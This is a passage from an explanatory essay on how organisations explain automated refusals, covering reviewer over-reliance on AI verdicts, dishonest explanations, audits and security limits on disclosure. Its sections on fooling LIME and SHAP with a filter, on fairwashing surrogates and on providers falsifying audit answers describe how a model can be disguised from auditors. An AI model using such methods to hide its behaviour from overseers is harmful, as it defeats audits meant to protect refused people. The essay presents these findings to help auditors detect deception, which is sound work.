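| Harmless, correctly marked | 65 | 86 |
| Harmless, wrongly marked malicious | 48 | 54 |
| Malicious, wrongly marked harmless | 17 | 46 |

Only the differences for emails that the AI marked harmless are statistically significant. Analysts who saw these verdicts agreed with them more often, whether the verdicts were right or wrong. Each analyst's queue had 19 harmless emails correctly marked and one malicious email wrongly marked harmless. On average, seeing the verdicts led an analyst to clear about four more harmless emails (19 × 0.21) and miss 0.29 more attacks, or one for every 14 extra harmless emails cleared. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on the attack.

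The analysts had reason to agree with the AI, because Bono had told them that 95 per cent of its "not malicious" verdicts were correct. The trial had no group that saw the verdict without the rationale, so we can't tell how much the borrowed text contributed to the missed attacks.

A harmless email that the AI marked malicious is the closest parallel to a wrongful refusal. Analysts who saw the AI's label also called these emails malicious 54 per cent of the time, while those working alone did so 48 per cent of the time. The explanation did not significantly increase this error, but it did not reduce it either. There were only five such emails, so these percentages are rough.

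### Agreement in the laboratory

Larger experiments with laypeople show a similar pattern. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, recruited 1,626 crowd workers to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer law school admission questions. The researchers chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as people, so that each could correct the other.

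On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82 per cent of the time and the AI was right 84 per cent of the time. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence were right 89 per cent of the time, and those who also saw the words that led to the answer were right 88 per cent of the time. On both the beer reviews and the law questions, explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so the effects roughly cancelled out.

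Book reviews were an exception, in that people who saw the AI's explanation were about 5 per cent more accurate when the AI was wrong than those who saw only its confidence. Most people could spot those mistakes unaided, so they may have learned to rely on the AI less. This suggests that an explanation is more useful to a reviewer who could have judged the case without it.

Bansal and colleagues also tried showing evidence for the opposite answer whenever the AI was unsure. This gave people a reason to doubt the AI's answer, and they agreed with it less often in those cases. But they still had to find the right answer themselves, and their overall accuracy did not improve significantly.

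Seeing the whole model can make its mistakes harder to correct. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues had 3,800 laypeople estimate the prices of New York flats with a model's help. Everyone saw the same predictions, but only some saw the formula. Two of the flats had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model greatly overvalued them. People who saw the formula corrected these errors less than people who didn't, apparently because they had too much to look at.

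When the researchers added a note that these flats were unusual, the disadvantage essentially disappeared. In an experiment where everyone made an estimate before seeing the model, people who saw the formula were also better at correcting the errors. A reviewer could likewise read the engineer's request and record a view before opening the score.

### People who have been refused

The engineer knows things that her reviewer doesn't, such as how long she has owned her laptop. If the log wrongly records it as new, she could spot the error from an attribution or a counterfactual that mentions the device, but not from a plain notice of refusal.

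Laypeople find formulas hard to use even when they can read them. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) asked 1,000 participants what simple models would predict if the input changed slightly. Participants' accuracy fell as the models required more operations. The engineer's formula takes five multiplications, four additions and a comparison with the threshold. With a counterfactual, she doesn't have to do these calculations to find a change that would alter the decision.

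Predicting a model's output is also different from contesting a decision based on it. The participants in these experiments had not lost an account or a loan, and they did not have to win an appeal. Amarasinghe and colleagues cite research in which success at predicting a model's output did not carry over to making good decisions with the model.

A notice could satisfy refused people without helping them find an error, so asking them whether it seems clear or fair would not show whether it helps. On the beer reviews, 70 per cent of Bansal and colleagues' participants found the AI's help useful when it gave explanations written by an expert and showed both sides if unsure, compared with 57 per cent when it showed only its confidence. The explanations did not make participants significantly more accurate.

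An empty explanation's power to win trust probably depends on how relevant it looks. Bansal and colleagues cite psychological research in which people became more likely to agree after hearing an explanation, even a wrong one. Bono's borrowed rationales fitted the emails they accompanied, and analysts often accepted the verdicts. But the fraud analysts were less confident when shown random or irrelevant features than when shown real explanations, and rated the quality of their information much lower. These analysts had the raw records and years of practice. A customer who reads that "unusual account activity" led to a refusal has neither, and may find a vague but relevant phrase harder to dismiss.

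A direct test would randomly assign refused people to receive a plain notice, an attribution or a counterfactual, and count how many wrongful refusals each group got reversed. It would have to count corrections separately from workarounds, because someone told to use another device may get in that way and never discover that the log contains an error about the first device.

### What a reviewer needs to overturn a score

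Suppose a thief with the engineer's password makes the same request, at the same hour, from another new laptop. The thief gets the same score of 85 and the same explanation, because the three features are identical. The reviewer can't tell from any attribution or counterfactual whether the engineer or the thief made the request. The reviewer needs records that the model didn't use, such as the on-call rota, the ticket for the failing database or a phone number on file. In the retailer's system, a senior analyst who receives an escalated purchase can contact the customer.

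Such checks take time. Amarasinghe and colleagues allowed ten minutes for each escalation, compared with 51 seconds for an ordinary review with the score. Rastogi and colleagues cite an average of 3,832 alerts a day at a security centre, of which staff ignore 62 per cent. Reviewing a day's alerts would take about 55 hours at 51 seconds each, and 639 hours at ten minutes each. An organisation can't investigate every alert thoroughly, but it can reserve the longer review for people who stand to lose an account or a job. It shouldn't rely on reviewers to ask for more time, since the fraud analysts escalated less than half as often when they were shown a score.

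The reviewer also needs the authority to let someone in, which European regulators expect when an organisation relies on human review, and a reason to use it. Amarasinghe and colleagues estimated that accepting a fraudulent purchase costs the retailer three times its value, while refusing a genuine one costs 0.8 times its value, including lost future custom. If p is the probability of fraud, refusing is cheaper when

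3p > 0.8(1 − p)

which is true whenever p is above 21 per cent. A reviewer who served the retailer perfectly would therefore refuse many customers who were probably honest. Better explanations would not change this, because the calculation leaves out what a refusal costs the customer. If an employer blames reviewers for every thief they admit and never for a colleague they lock out, they have a similar reason to leave the engineer's refusal in place.

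How often reviewers overturn scores is a poor measure of their accuracy, because they may be overturning the wrong ones. An employer can use Bono's method to test them, adding past cases with known outcomes to the queue and giving those cases deliberately wrong scores. The test cases should include wrongful refusals as well as missed thieves, because a team can be good at catching one kind of error and poor at catching the other. If reviewers uphold most of the planted refusals, the employer can't count their review as protection for the people it refuses.

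## Whether an outsider can detect a false explanation

An employer can check an explanation against its own model. The engineer has only the refusal and the reason she received, and a dishonest employer could have picked that reason because it sounds acceptable. In *The Bouncer Problem*, Le Merrer and Trédan (2019) compare this to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour. He can't admit it because such discrimination is illegal, so he tells them they have the wrong shoes.

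### Why one explanation can't expose the lie

Le Merrer and Trédan divide the features into permitted ones, written x_l, and forbidden ones, written x_d. A forbidden feature is any that the provider doesn't want to admit using, whether because the law prohibits it or because it is a business secret. A model C is legitimate if changing the forbidden features never changes its decision:

C(x_l, x_d) = C(x_l, x_d′) for every x_l, x_d and x_d′

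A dishonest provider then proceeds as follows:

1. Decide the case with a model that uses forbidden features. Call the decision y.
2. Find a legitimate model C′ that gives the same decision for this person, so that C′(x_l) = y.
3. Send the person the decision y with an explanation of C′.

In the example of the access score that adds 30 points for anyone born abroad, the engineer's colleague used a new device at a usual hour, scored 60 and was refused. The employer might explain that it refuses requests from new devices. The colleague can confirm that the device was new and that such a rule would lead to a refusal, but can't see whether the employer applies the rule to anybody else.

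The provider can always find a suitable C′, such as a model that refuses requests with exactly this person's permitted features and grants all others. Many less contrived choices also exist, because half of all legitimate yes-or-no models agree with any given decision. Each model can be paired with one that reverses all its decisions, and exactly one of the two gives the decision y. A single explanation is therefore equally consistent with an honest provider that uses C′ and a dishonest one that doesn't.

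The proof assumes that the explanation states a full reason and never contradicts the decision. These assumptions favor the person, because most real notices are vaguer, which makes deception easier.

### Searching for an incoherent pair

Someone can expose the lie by finding an incoherent pair, which is two people who are alike in every permitted feature but get different decisions. A colleague born locally who made the same request from a new device would score 30 and get in, so the two would form an incoherent pair.

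If two requests differ only in a forbidden feature and get different decisions, the model uses that feature, provided the model stayed the same between the two requests. Every model whose decisions depend on a forbidden feature produces at least one such pair, but proving that none exists would mean testing every possible input, which is impossible for a model with many features. Anti-discrimination groups look for such pairs at club doors by sending people who differ only in skin colour.

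Le Merrer and Trédan measured how hard such pairs are to find in German credit data, which describes 1,000 bank customers by 24 features. They trained 30 small neural networks to separate good credit risks from bad ones, and treated four features as forbidden: employment, age, foreigner status, and a combined feature for sex and personal status. For each network, they took 50 customers outside its training data and replaced each customer's forbidden values with those of the other 49 in turn. Swapping all four features together changed the decision in 4.25 per cent of trials.

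If each trial has the same independent probability p of exposing the model, the chance that n trials all fail to do so is (1 − p)ⁿ. To reduce that chance to 1 per cent, a tester needs

n = ln(0.01) / ln(1 − p)

With p at 0.0425, this is 4.605 / 0.0434, or about 106.04, so 107 pairs are enough. The paper gives 160 pairs for 99 per cent confidence, but the formula produces 160 only if the accepted chance of failure is 0.1 per cent. The paper's other estimates also fit that level, so its figures appear to be for 99.9 per cent confidence.

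| Features swapped | Decisions that changed | Pairs for 99% confidence | Pairs for 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | 1.86% | 246 | 368 |
| Sex and personal status | 0.27% | 1,704 | 2,555 |
| Age | 1.40% | 327 | 490 |
| Foreigner status | 2.27% | 201 | 301 |
| All four | 4.25% | 107 | 160 |

The paper also lists 490 pairs for employment and 368 for age, which is the wrong way round for the rates it reports.

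These numbers are averages across networks. The standard deviation for all four features was 3.13 percentage points, so some networks would have needed far more pairs. Nobody built the networks to discriminate, so the rates measure how much ordinary credit models relied on these features.

Le Merrer and Trédan conclude that an isolated user has little practical chance of detecting the deception. That conclusion is reasonable for the engineer's colleague, who can't submit 107 pairs of requests under different identities and might be blocked for trying. A regulator with query access, however, could easily submit even 2,555 pairs.

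Severe discrimination also takes fewer pairs to detect. Suppose belonging to the favoured group never hurts anyone, and let s be the share of that group who get in. If the other group's rate is α times as high, the chance that a pair is incoherent is s(1 − α). A US rule of thumb for employment discrimination sets the cut-off at α = 0.8. With that value and s = 0.5, the chance is 10 per cent, and 44 pairs are enough for 99 per cent confidence.

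### Surrogates chosen to flatter

A provider can also mislead a whole group with one explanation. *Fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical group that sues over unfair decisions and demands to know how the model works. The provider responds with a surrogate, a short list of rules that mostly matches the model's decisions but treats men and women, or black and white people, more equally than the model does.

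Their software, LaundryML, adapts CORELS, the algorithm that produced Rudin's three-rule alternative to COMPAS. It searches for rule lists that minimise

(1 − β) × errors + β × unfairness + λ × length

Errors are cases where the list disagrees with the opaque model. Unfairness is the gap between two groups' rates of favourable predictions, and a higher β gives it more weight. The software produced 50 lists in each run, and a provider could choose the most convenient one. The table shows the best ones for two datasets.

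| Data | Gap in the opaque model | Gap in the surrogate | Cases where they agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, by sex | 13 points | 5.8 points | 90.8% |
| Reoffending, by race | 17 points | 8.0 points | 74.8% |

An auditing tool ranked sex as the second most important feature in the income model, but sex came last in the surrogate.

Individual complaints were easier to answer. The researchers tested LaundryML on 2,634 women whom the income model had rejected and whose nearest neighbours in the data showed a gap between men and women. For each woman, LaundryML found rules that gave the same decision and showed no gap among those neighbours.

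The reoffending surrogate, which explains decisions for the whole group, disagrees with the model in about a quarter of cases, so about one member in four could apply the published rules to their own record and get the opposite of the decision they received. But this wouldn't prove deceit, since some of Guidotti and colleagues' honest surrogates also contradicted the decision they were meant to explain.

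### Attributions that hide a feature

An auditor with query access can compute attributions independently instead of trusting the provider's. But LIME and Kernel SHAP rely on artificial cases, many of which don't resemble anything a real person would submit. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) describes models that exploit this difference. A filter predicts whether each case is real, then sends those it labels real to a biased model and the rest to a harmless one, so the attribution mostly describes the harmless model.

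The biased models in the experiment based their decisions only on race or gender. The table shows how often the attack moved that feature out of first place in the attribution when the harmless model used a single unrelated feature.

| Data | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 100% | 84% |
| Crime in US communities | 100% | 100% |
| German credit | 91% | 85% |

The attack succeeded less often against SHAP when the harmless model used two features instead of one, working in 67 per cent of COMPAS cases and 71 per cent of cases in the crime data. Slack and colleagues attribute this to local accuracy, the rule that the shares must add up, which tends to spread them over several features.

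Fooling SHAP also had a drawback for the provider, because the disguised models matched the original biased model on only 75 to 91 per cent of real cases. The filter probably misclassified some real people as artificial. The models disguised to fool LIME matched the original on every real case.

Models built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP, so an auditor should run both. Conflicting results would be a reason to look further but not evidence of an attack, since the two methods often disagree about models that haven't been manipulated. Testing with realistic cases is a stronger precaution. Le Merrer and Trédan swapped features between real customers, which produced profiles that would be harder for a filter to identify as fake. Their other approach, which put a random value into one forbidden feature, found incoherent pairs more often, in 8.09 per cent of trials, but a provider might recognise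 those profiles as fakes.

### Comparing notes

People who are refused access can pool what they know. Le Merrer and Trédan recommend this, and mention researchers who used 43 Uber accounts to study the company's surge pricing. If a union collected everyone's requests at the engineer's company, including the approved ones, it would soon find that the employer had approved other requests from new devices.

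The number of cases an outsider needs to detect false explanations depends on how widely each explanation applies. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) treats an explanation as a simple rule together with the region where it is supposed to hold. An outsider can test the rule only with cases that fall in that region. The paper proves that the amount of data needed grows roughly in inverse proportion to the share of cases in the smallest region.

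This is manageable for the engineer. Suppose her employer says it refuses all requests from a new device at an unusual hour. If one request in ten comes from a new device, one in five comes at an unusual hour, and the two are independent, the rule covers one request in 50. About ten of 500 pooled requests could then contradict it.

A model with many features is much harder to check this way. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg construct an example in which, for some people, any linear explanation is either wrong for at least a sixth of the cases in its region or has a region that covers at most 3^(1−d) of all cases, where d is the number of features. With 20 features, that is about one case in 1.2 billion, so the union would never find a second person to compare. They conclude that users can't verify such explanations without more access to the model. They accept that rules about a few columns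 of data can still be checkable. Their analysis does not cover SHAP, whose shares don't come with a region.

Pooling may also help against surrogates that make a model look fairer than it is. Aïvodji and colleagues found that their rule lists fitted people outside the suing group slightly less well than those inside it, so the explanation might start to fail as the group grew. However, a follow-up, *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021), found that misleading surrogates can also fit people added to the group.

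Counterfactuals are easier to test because each one is a definite claim about another request. If the employer tells the engineer that a known device would have got her in, she can test that by bringing one. *XAudit* (2022) finds counterfactuals extremely helpful for auditing whether a model is sensitive to a particular feature. In a linear model, the nearest counterfactual by straight-line distance changes every feature with nonzero weight, so a truthful answer would reveal that birthplace counted. But a dishonest employer could leave birthplace out of the search and still offer a change that works.

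### Audits that a provider can't prepare for

Regulators often have to announce an audit, which gives the provider time to prepare. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a Reuters investigation into Meta's public library of advertisements. According to Reuters, Meta tracked the searches that Japanese regulators used to look for scam adverts, ran those searches itself and deleted what it found. The regulators saw a cleaner library, but Meta had not introduced systematic checks on its advertisers.

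Godinot and colleagues study audits that compare the decisions two groups receive. Such audits don't test explanations directly, but a large gap between the groups gives an auditor a reason to doubt explanations that never mention anything related to the group. The gap doesn't prove that the model uses group membership, since other features may be correlated with it.

A provider can pass the audit by falsifying very few answers. If the auditor submits 200 people from each group, changing one answer moves that group's approval rate by half a percentage point, so two false answers out of 400 can hide a gap of one percentage point.

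Godinot and colleagues' method requires the provider to answer a much larger set of cases and commit to the answers. The auditor uses a cryptographic technique to read only some of the answers, without revealing which. It includes a few test cases whose true answers it already knows, for example from the public version of the service. If the provider falsifies any of those answers, the auditor detects it.

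In a simulation with COMPAS data, a provider that wanted to hide half of its racial gap had to change 39 of 1,389 answers in an ordinary audit and 156 of 2,778 under the new method. With 50 test cases, the chance of catching the provider rose from 68 to 90 per cent. This comparison may overstate the method's advantage, because 156 changes are enough to pass four times out of five, and the proof doesn't rule out passing with fewer. The method also did little for small groups. In a text dataset where the smaller language group made up 8 per cent of cases, the chance of detection rose only from 1.5 to 2.8 per cent.

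An auditor can also check whether a provider's answers are less accurate than they should be. In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) give the auditor a private set of cases with known correct results. A provider that falsifies answers to look fair will usually get more of these cases wrong. The set must stay secret, because a provider that knows what the auditor expects can always choose answers that look both fair and accurate.

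Even with a secret collection, the auditor has to allow for honest mistakes. The honest models in the experiments got roughly 10 to 20 per cent of the cases wrong, and a dishonest provider can hide its false answers among such errors. On three of the four tasks where the researchers varied the size of the audit, a provider could still conceal some unfairness from an auditor with 5,000 cases. On the fourth, an easier task of judging whether a celebrity in a photograph was smiling, honest models made so few mistakes that the auditor could detect a dishonest one.

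### A lie or a mistake

Incoherent pairs can also arise without deception. The employer may have retrained the model or moved the threshold between the two colleagues' requests. The colleagues may differ in a permitted feature that neither knows about, such as how often each has failed an extra check. Le Merrer and Trédan assume one fixed model and a known list of features in their proof, but acknowledge that users of large platforms rarely have such a list. Stripe alters the reported score on a few payments, which could also give two identical customers different scores. Testers can rule out some of these causes by submitting the two requests close together, then repeating them in reverse order.

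*Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023) compares the answers a provider gives auditors with those ordinary users see, and estimates how many mismatches to expect if the provider is honest. The two sources rarely match perfectly. For instance, the auditors' records may state a person's gender while the public website shows only a name, so the auditor has to guess the gender. The paper's rule for guessing gender from French first names was right 94.2 per cent of the time, so an honest provider would show about seven mismatches in 127 comparisons. The auditor suspects manipulation only if the count is clearly higher than chance would explain.

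In a simulation with income data, 127 such comparisons, out of a budget of 750 queries, detected a manipulating provider 70 per cent of the time. The researchers warn that the expected error rate must come from an independent source, because a provider that supplied the figure could overstate it and pass off its own manipulation as noise.

Their method tests separately whether a provider is unfair and whether it is manipulating the audit, which is useful because the two call for different legal responses. But too many mismatches show only that auditors and users got different answers. A provider that forgot to update the auditors' copy of the model would fail just like one that doctored it.

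Errors that all favour the organisation do not prove that it lied. Most of the reversals that Van den Bulck and colleagues found in generated notices also favoured the organisation, so an employer that uses a language model could send hundreds of false reasons in good faith. Similarly, CK could not have told from her papers alone whether Dun & Bradstreet's good score for her was a deception or a mistake.

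Some misleading explanations contain no false statements. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) describes a bank that prefers customers from one demographic group. The bank could tell a refused applicant that they would have got the loan if they had belonged to that group, or if they had twice the income. Both explanations may be true of the model, but the bank gives only the second. An applicant who doubled their income would get the loan, so testing the explanation would only confirm it. To discover what the bank left out, someone has to run the model with the applicant's group changed and their income kept the same.

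Why an explanation is false may matter less to the person refused than to a regulator deciding on a penalty. A mistaken explanation breaches the duty the Court of Justice set out in CK's case just as a dishonest one does. The colleague born abroad can therefore challenge the explanation by showing it is wrong, without proving what the employer intended. Proving a lie would take other evidence, such as messages in which staff discussed several possible reasons and chose one that didn't mention birthplace.

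## When security is a reason not to explain

When colleagues compare their access refusals to check an employer's explanations, they also learn how the score works. Thieves working together could do the same, so organisations have a real reason to keep some explanations secret. The strength of that reason depends mainly on what an intruder could change after reading the explanation.

### What one reason gives away

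Suppose a thief with the engineer's password scores 85 from a new laptop at night. If the thief reads on the refusal screen that the request would have gone through at her usual hour, he can wait until morning, score 45 and get in. If he reads instead that it would have gone through from a known device, he needs her laptop. Both statements are true and the engineer could act on either, but the first is much more useful to the thief.

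| Reason for the refusal | What the engineer can do | What a thief with her password can do |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual hour | Wait | Wait |
| High data volume | Ask for less | Ask for less |
| New device | Use her old laptop | Nothing, without getting hold of a device the system knows |
| Password exposed in a known breach | Reset it after a second proof of identity | Nothing, without passing the same proof |

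An explanation can also reveal the engineer's habits. A thief who reads "you normally work from nine to five" instead of the vaguer "unusual hour" learns when to come back.

In these examples the thief is impersonating someone else, so the employer can keep the screen vague and give the engineer the full reasons by phone once it has confirmed her identity. This doesn't work when the organisation suspects the account holder, as Uber suspected its drivers, because confirming the person's identity doesn't settle the suspicion. The safest reasons to disclose are then those a person can resolve only by doing what the organisation wants. For example, a company that gives access to qualified security testers takes little risk by telling an applicant that a certificate is missing, provided it checks certificates properly.

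### What many explanations give away

Two explanations could be enough to reveal the engineer's formula. Suppose a group of thieves knows that the score has three features and that only the device and the hour interact. For a new device at a usual hour with a high data volume, the Shapley values are 20 for the device, 0 for the hour and 15 for the volume. For the engineer's request, they are 35, 25 and 15. The device's value has risen by 15, which is half the interaction, so the interaction is worth 30 and the hour alone is worth 25 − 15 = 10. Subtracting the three Shapley values from the engineer's score of 85 leaves the starting value of 10. Without explanations, all eight decisions would reveal only that the system refuses a new device at an unusual hour.

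Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, studied this effect for explanations that report a model's gradients. In a linear model the gradient is the list of weights, so one explanation reveals all of them. They also gave a method for reconstructing a small neural network with d features and one layer of h hidden units, the elements that compute between input and output, from on the order of h log h gradients. A method that uses only the model's decisions needs at least on the order of d × h of them, according to *SoK* (2026), a review of such attacks. With 300 features and 100 hidden units, and ignoring constant factors, that is about 460 gradients against 30,000 decisions. Doubling the number of features doubles the number of decisions needed but doesn't change the number of gradients.

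The experiments also showed that gradients reduce the number of queries needed to copy a model. On images of handwritten digits, a copy reached 95 per cent accuracy after 10 queries that returned gradients, compared with 1,000 that returned only labels. For two larger image networks, gradients cut the number of queries roughly tenfold, but the accuracy target was lower.

An attacker in this research chooses the inputs and receives an exact gradient for each one. The engineer gets one explanation of one request, perhaps only a few words long. The results are therefore a good reason not to run a public service that returns exact attributions for any input, but they give little reason to avoid telling her that her laptop was unfamiliar. Organised fraudsters with hundreds of accounts can learn more than the engineer but less than the attacker in the research, and an organisation can make their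 work harder by rounding the numbers in its explanations or limiting how many it gives.

Explanations can also expose the people in the training data. Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019), in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, tested whether an attacker could use an explanation to tell if a particular record had been used in training. Models tend to make more confident predictions on records they were trained on, and gradient-based explanations leaked a significant amount of information about which records these were. *Explanations Leak* (2026) found that counterfactuals also make such attacks highly effective. Amsterdam trained Smart Check on past investigations, so anyone who found a resident in that data would learn that the city had investigated them.

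### What protection costs

Researchers have found defences that work well against the attacks they tested. *DeepLeak* (2026) measured leakage from 15 explanation methods and cut it by up to 95 per cent, with little loss of usefulness. *TIER* (2026) changed how the model was trained, which reduced the success of attacks to the level of random guessing while the model performed almost as well as before. *Explanations Leak* used differential privacy, which limits how much any single record can influence the model, and found that this doesn't necessarily make explanations worse. These defences could still fail against a better attack, but an organisation that refuses all explanations to protect its training data should say which of them it has tried.

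For a refused person, a defence built into training is better than one that alters the explanation. *DeepLeak* protects explanations by methods such as adding noise to them. Noise of six points could turn the engineer's 35 for the device into 29 and her 25 for the hour into 31, which would reverse the order of her reasons. Her employer would then have trouble claiming to have explained the procedure "actually applied". Noise added during training changes the model, but the employer can still explain exactly what the changed model did.

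### What an intruder can already read

Much of what a vague refusal leaves out is already public. Microsoft publishes descriptions of 19 sign-in detections for Entra ID Protection. The check for unfamiliar sign-ins may consider the network address, location, device and browser. The check for atypical travel compares the time between two sign-ins with the time the journey would take, and has a learning period of 14 days or 10 logins, whichever ends first. Elastic also publishes a rule for collecting these alerts, *Entra ID Protection*, which lists many of the same signals.

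Microsoft also publishes the advice that would help a blocked user most, which is to contact IT staff or try signing in from a familiar location or device. If that sign-in succeeds, the service clears the risk. An employer that puts this counterfactual on the refusal screen gives away almost nothing, because usually only the real user can follow it.

The weights, the exact thresholds and the way signals combine are not public, and keeping them secret has some security value. An employer can also fairly object that telling an intruder which detection fired helps them more than a public list of 19 detections does. That objection is strong when the intruder could avoid the detection next time by behaving differently, but weak for the new laptop, since an intruder already knows which laptop they are using.

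### What operators tell the people they refuse

Microsoft gives administrators more information than it gives users. In *We have detected something unusual about this sign in*, IBN (2022) asked on Microsoft's forum how to help a colleague who had received that message, and learned that an administrator would have to review the risk and decide whether to unblock the account. In *Error Code*, SRIKANTH V.L (2025) copied another sign-in message to the forum. It tells users that their sign-in succeeded but "does not meet the criteria" for access, and suggests that the browser, app or location might be the cause.

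Refusals under written rules are often clearer. Microsoft gives the example of an error page that tells users they need a compliant device, so they know what to fix. The company evidently doesn't consider every reason dangerous to disclose.

Even administrators with the premium licence don't always get a reason. According to Microsoft, when the service automatically blocks a sign-in because its confidence of risk is very high, the log entry mentions only built-in protections and "high confidence of risk". The engineer's IT department then can't explain what made the sign-in look risky.

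Companies that vet people for access to AI models with strong cyber capabilities set a different limit on what they explain. If OpenAI removes someone's Daybreak access because their account security or subscription no longer qualifies, the notice identifies the requirement that changed, but the company withholds the details of its verification checks. This division is sensible in principle, because a person can meet the security requirement only by securing the account, while details of the checks might help an impostor pass them.

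Withholding reasons can also hide faults. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher describes passing the identity check and still being turned down. Support staff gave no reason and said the programme didn't support retries or appeals. The researcher suspected a bug, partly because a colleague on the same team had got through after several attempts on different devices. This is one person's account, and the suspicion may be wrong, but nobody who could see the reason would discuss it. OpenAI's newer guidance allows another attempt if the verification page offers one. Its contract for business customers lets the company suspend or end access "in its sole discretion" and without a refund.

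Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) tells applicants in advance what evidence to bring. A penetration-testing firm that wants the middle tier, for example, can offer a recognised testing accreditation or a recent credit for finding a vulnerability. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days, preferably with stronger evidence. An earlier version of the page also listed general grounds for refusal, including the nature of an organisation's work, its legal environment and whether it mainly serves military, intelligence or police customers.

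These lists are more useful than no explanation, because a refused firm can compare itself with them. But a firm with a valid accreditation still can't tell whether Anthropic doubted the document, objected to its customers or made a mistake. If the firm reapplies, it gets another decision but doesn't learn the reason for the first. Anthropic describes no separate appeal for this programme, and keeps the right to narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

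### What the law lets an organisation withhold

Under the GDPR, a European company needs a specific law behind it to refuse an explanation on security grounds alone. Article 23 lets EU or national legislation restrict the rights of access and explanation for purposes such as national security, public security and the detection of crime. The restriction must be necessary and proportionate, respect the essence of the right, and come with safeguards. Without such a law, the company can still argue that an explanation would harm other people's rights. That argument has to be weighed case by case, as the Court of Justice required for trade secrets.

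Article 86 of the AI Act incorporates these limits. Under its second paragraph, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, the right to an explanation doesn't apply where EU law, or national law that complies with it, makes an exception or restricts the right. A person who overcomes the difficulties with dates and high-risk systems could still be denied an explanation under a national security statute.

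Money laundering is the clearest case in which the law requires silence. *Article 73 Prohibition of disclosure* of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2024) bars a bank from telling customers that it is assessing their transactions for suspicion or has reported them to the authorities. A suspect who knew might move the money or destroy evidence. The regulation applies from July 2027 and replaces older rules that already contain a similar ban.

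In the same regulation, *Article 76 Processing of personal data* allows a bank to use automated or AI-based processes to decide whether to take on or keep a customer, but a human must be meaningfully involved. The customer may obtain an explanation of the decision and challenge it, "except in relation to a report" of suspicion. On the natural reading, a bank that closes an account because of an expired passport has to explain the closure, even if it also uses a risk score.

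Withholding an explanation can itself tip off a suspect. If a bank closes 1,000 accounts, 100 of them because of suspicion reports, and explains every closure except those 100, any customer who receives no reason can infer that there was a report. If the bank instead gives those 100 customers and another 300 the same broad reason, only one in four of the customers who receive it was reported. However, the 300 lose a more precise reason that they could have challenged. The broad reason must also be true of everyone who receives it, or the bank is protecting its investigation with a false explanation.

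### The passenger-data judgment

Airlines send their passengers' booking records to European police units. Under a 2016 directive, the units compare these records with databases and with criteria meant to pick out people not yet known to the police who are involved in terrorism or serious crime. A Belgian human rights group challenged Belgium's version of these rules. In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), the Court of Justice of the European Union upheld the directive but read it narrowly.

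The directive requires "pre-determined" criteria. The court concluded that this rules out self-learning systems that can change the assessment process, the criteria or their weights without human intervention or review. Its second reason, quoted in *A Directive altered beyond recognition*, was that AI's opacity might make it impossible to understand why a program had flagged a passenger, who could then lose the right to an effective remedy in court.

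Verfassungsblog (2023) considers the exact scope of the ban debatable. A neural network that police train once and then freeze doesn't change its own criteria, so the court's first reason doesn't clearly cover it. The second reason does cover it if nobody can work out why the network flagged someone. A readable scorecard that an analyst reviews before each update would probably avoid both problems.

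The court had evidence that flagged passengers need a remedy. In 2018 and 2019, staff who reviewed the automated matches found that at least five of every six people flagged had been flagged wrongly. The court required this human review and clear criteria for it.

It also set out how much a passenger must be able to learn. While the authorities are handling the case, they don't have to reveal the criteria or the program, but the passenger must be able to understand how these work well enough to decide whether to sue. Once the case is in court, the judge must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence, including the criteria and how the program works. The passenger must be able to examine them too, unless state security is under threat.

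This ruling interprets one directive, so the engineer can't use it against her employer. Its reasoning is still awkward for any public authority that defends an opaque score on security grounds. Such an authority could keep a readable rule secret and still show it to a judge, but if nobody understands its model, it can't show the judge a rule like that.

### The no-fly list

The US no-fly list bars people from flights to, from, within or over the country. Officials nominate people for it, and the standard is a reasonable suspicion that the person poses one of four kinds of terrorist threat. Courts reviewing the list, which is not a learned score, have had to decide how much a government can hide from someone it calls dangerous.

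Travellers who complained before 2015 received a letter that neither confirmed nor denied that they were on the US No Fly List. Ten people sued in 2010, and in *Latif et al v. United States Department of Justice et al* (2014) a federal court in Oregon ruled the procedure unconstitutional. The government then told several of the plaintiffs that they were not on the list.

Under the new procedure, a listed traveller learns that they are on the list and can ask for more information. A second letter identifies which of the four grounds applies and may include an unclassified summary of the evidence. The traveller can reply with evidence of their own, and the head of the Transportation Security Administration makes the final decision, which the traveller can challenge in court.

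Four US citizens who remained on the list argued that this was still not enough. In *Kashem v. Barr* (2019), the Ninth Circuit appeals court weighed their interest in travelling, the risk of a mistake, the value of further safeguards and the government's interest in security. The government had given three of the men fairly detailed allegations. It had told the fourth, in one sentence, that it had concerns about "the nature and purpose" of his trip to Yemen in 2010, and had shown the rest of its case against him only to the judge.

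According to an excerpt from the ruling published by Alexi, the men had asked the government to show the classified material to lawyers with security clearance. The court upheld the procedure without this disclosure, finding that the procedure was constitutionally sufficient or that any error was harmless in their cases. It did not decide whether the same procedure would be adequate in a different case. The ACLU, the civil liberties group that represented the men, argues that they never got meaningful notice, evidence or a hearing.

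### Four ways to explain less

Governments and companies can disclose only part of a reason, disclose it later, or disclose it to someone other than the affected person. That person can contest different things in each case.

| Compromise | What the affected person can contest | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
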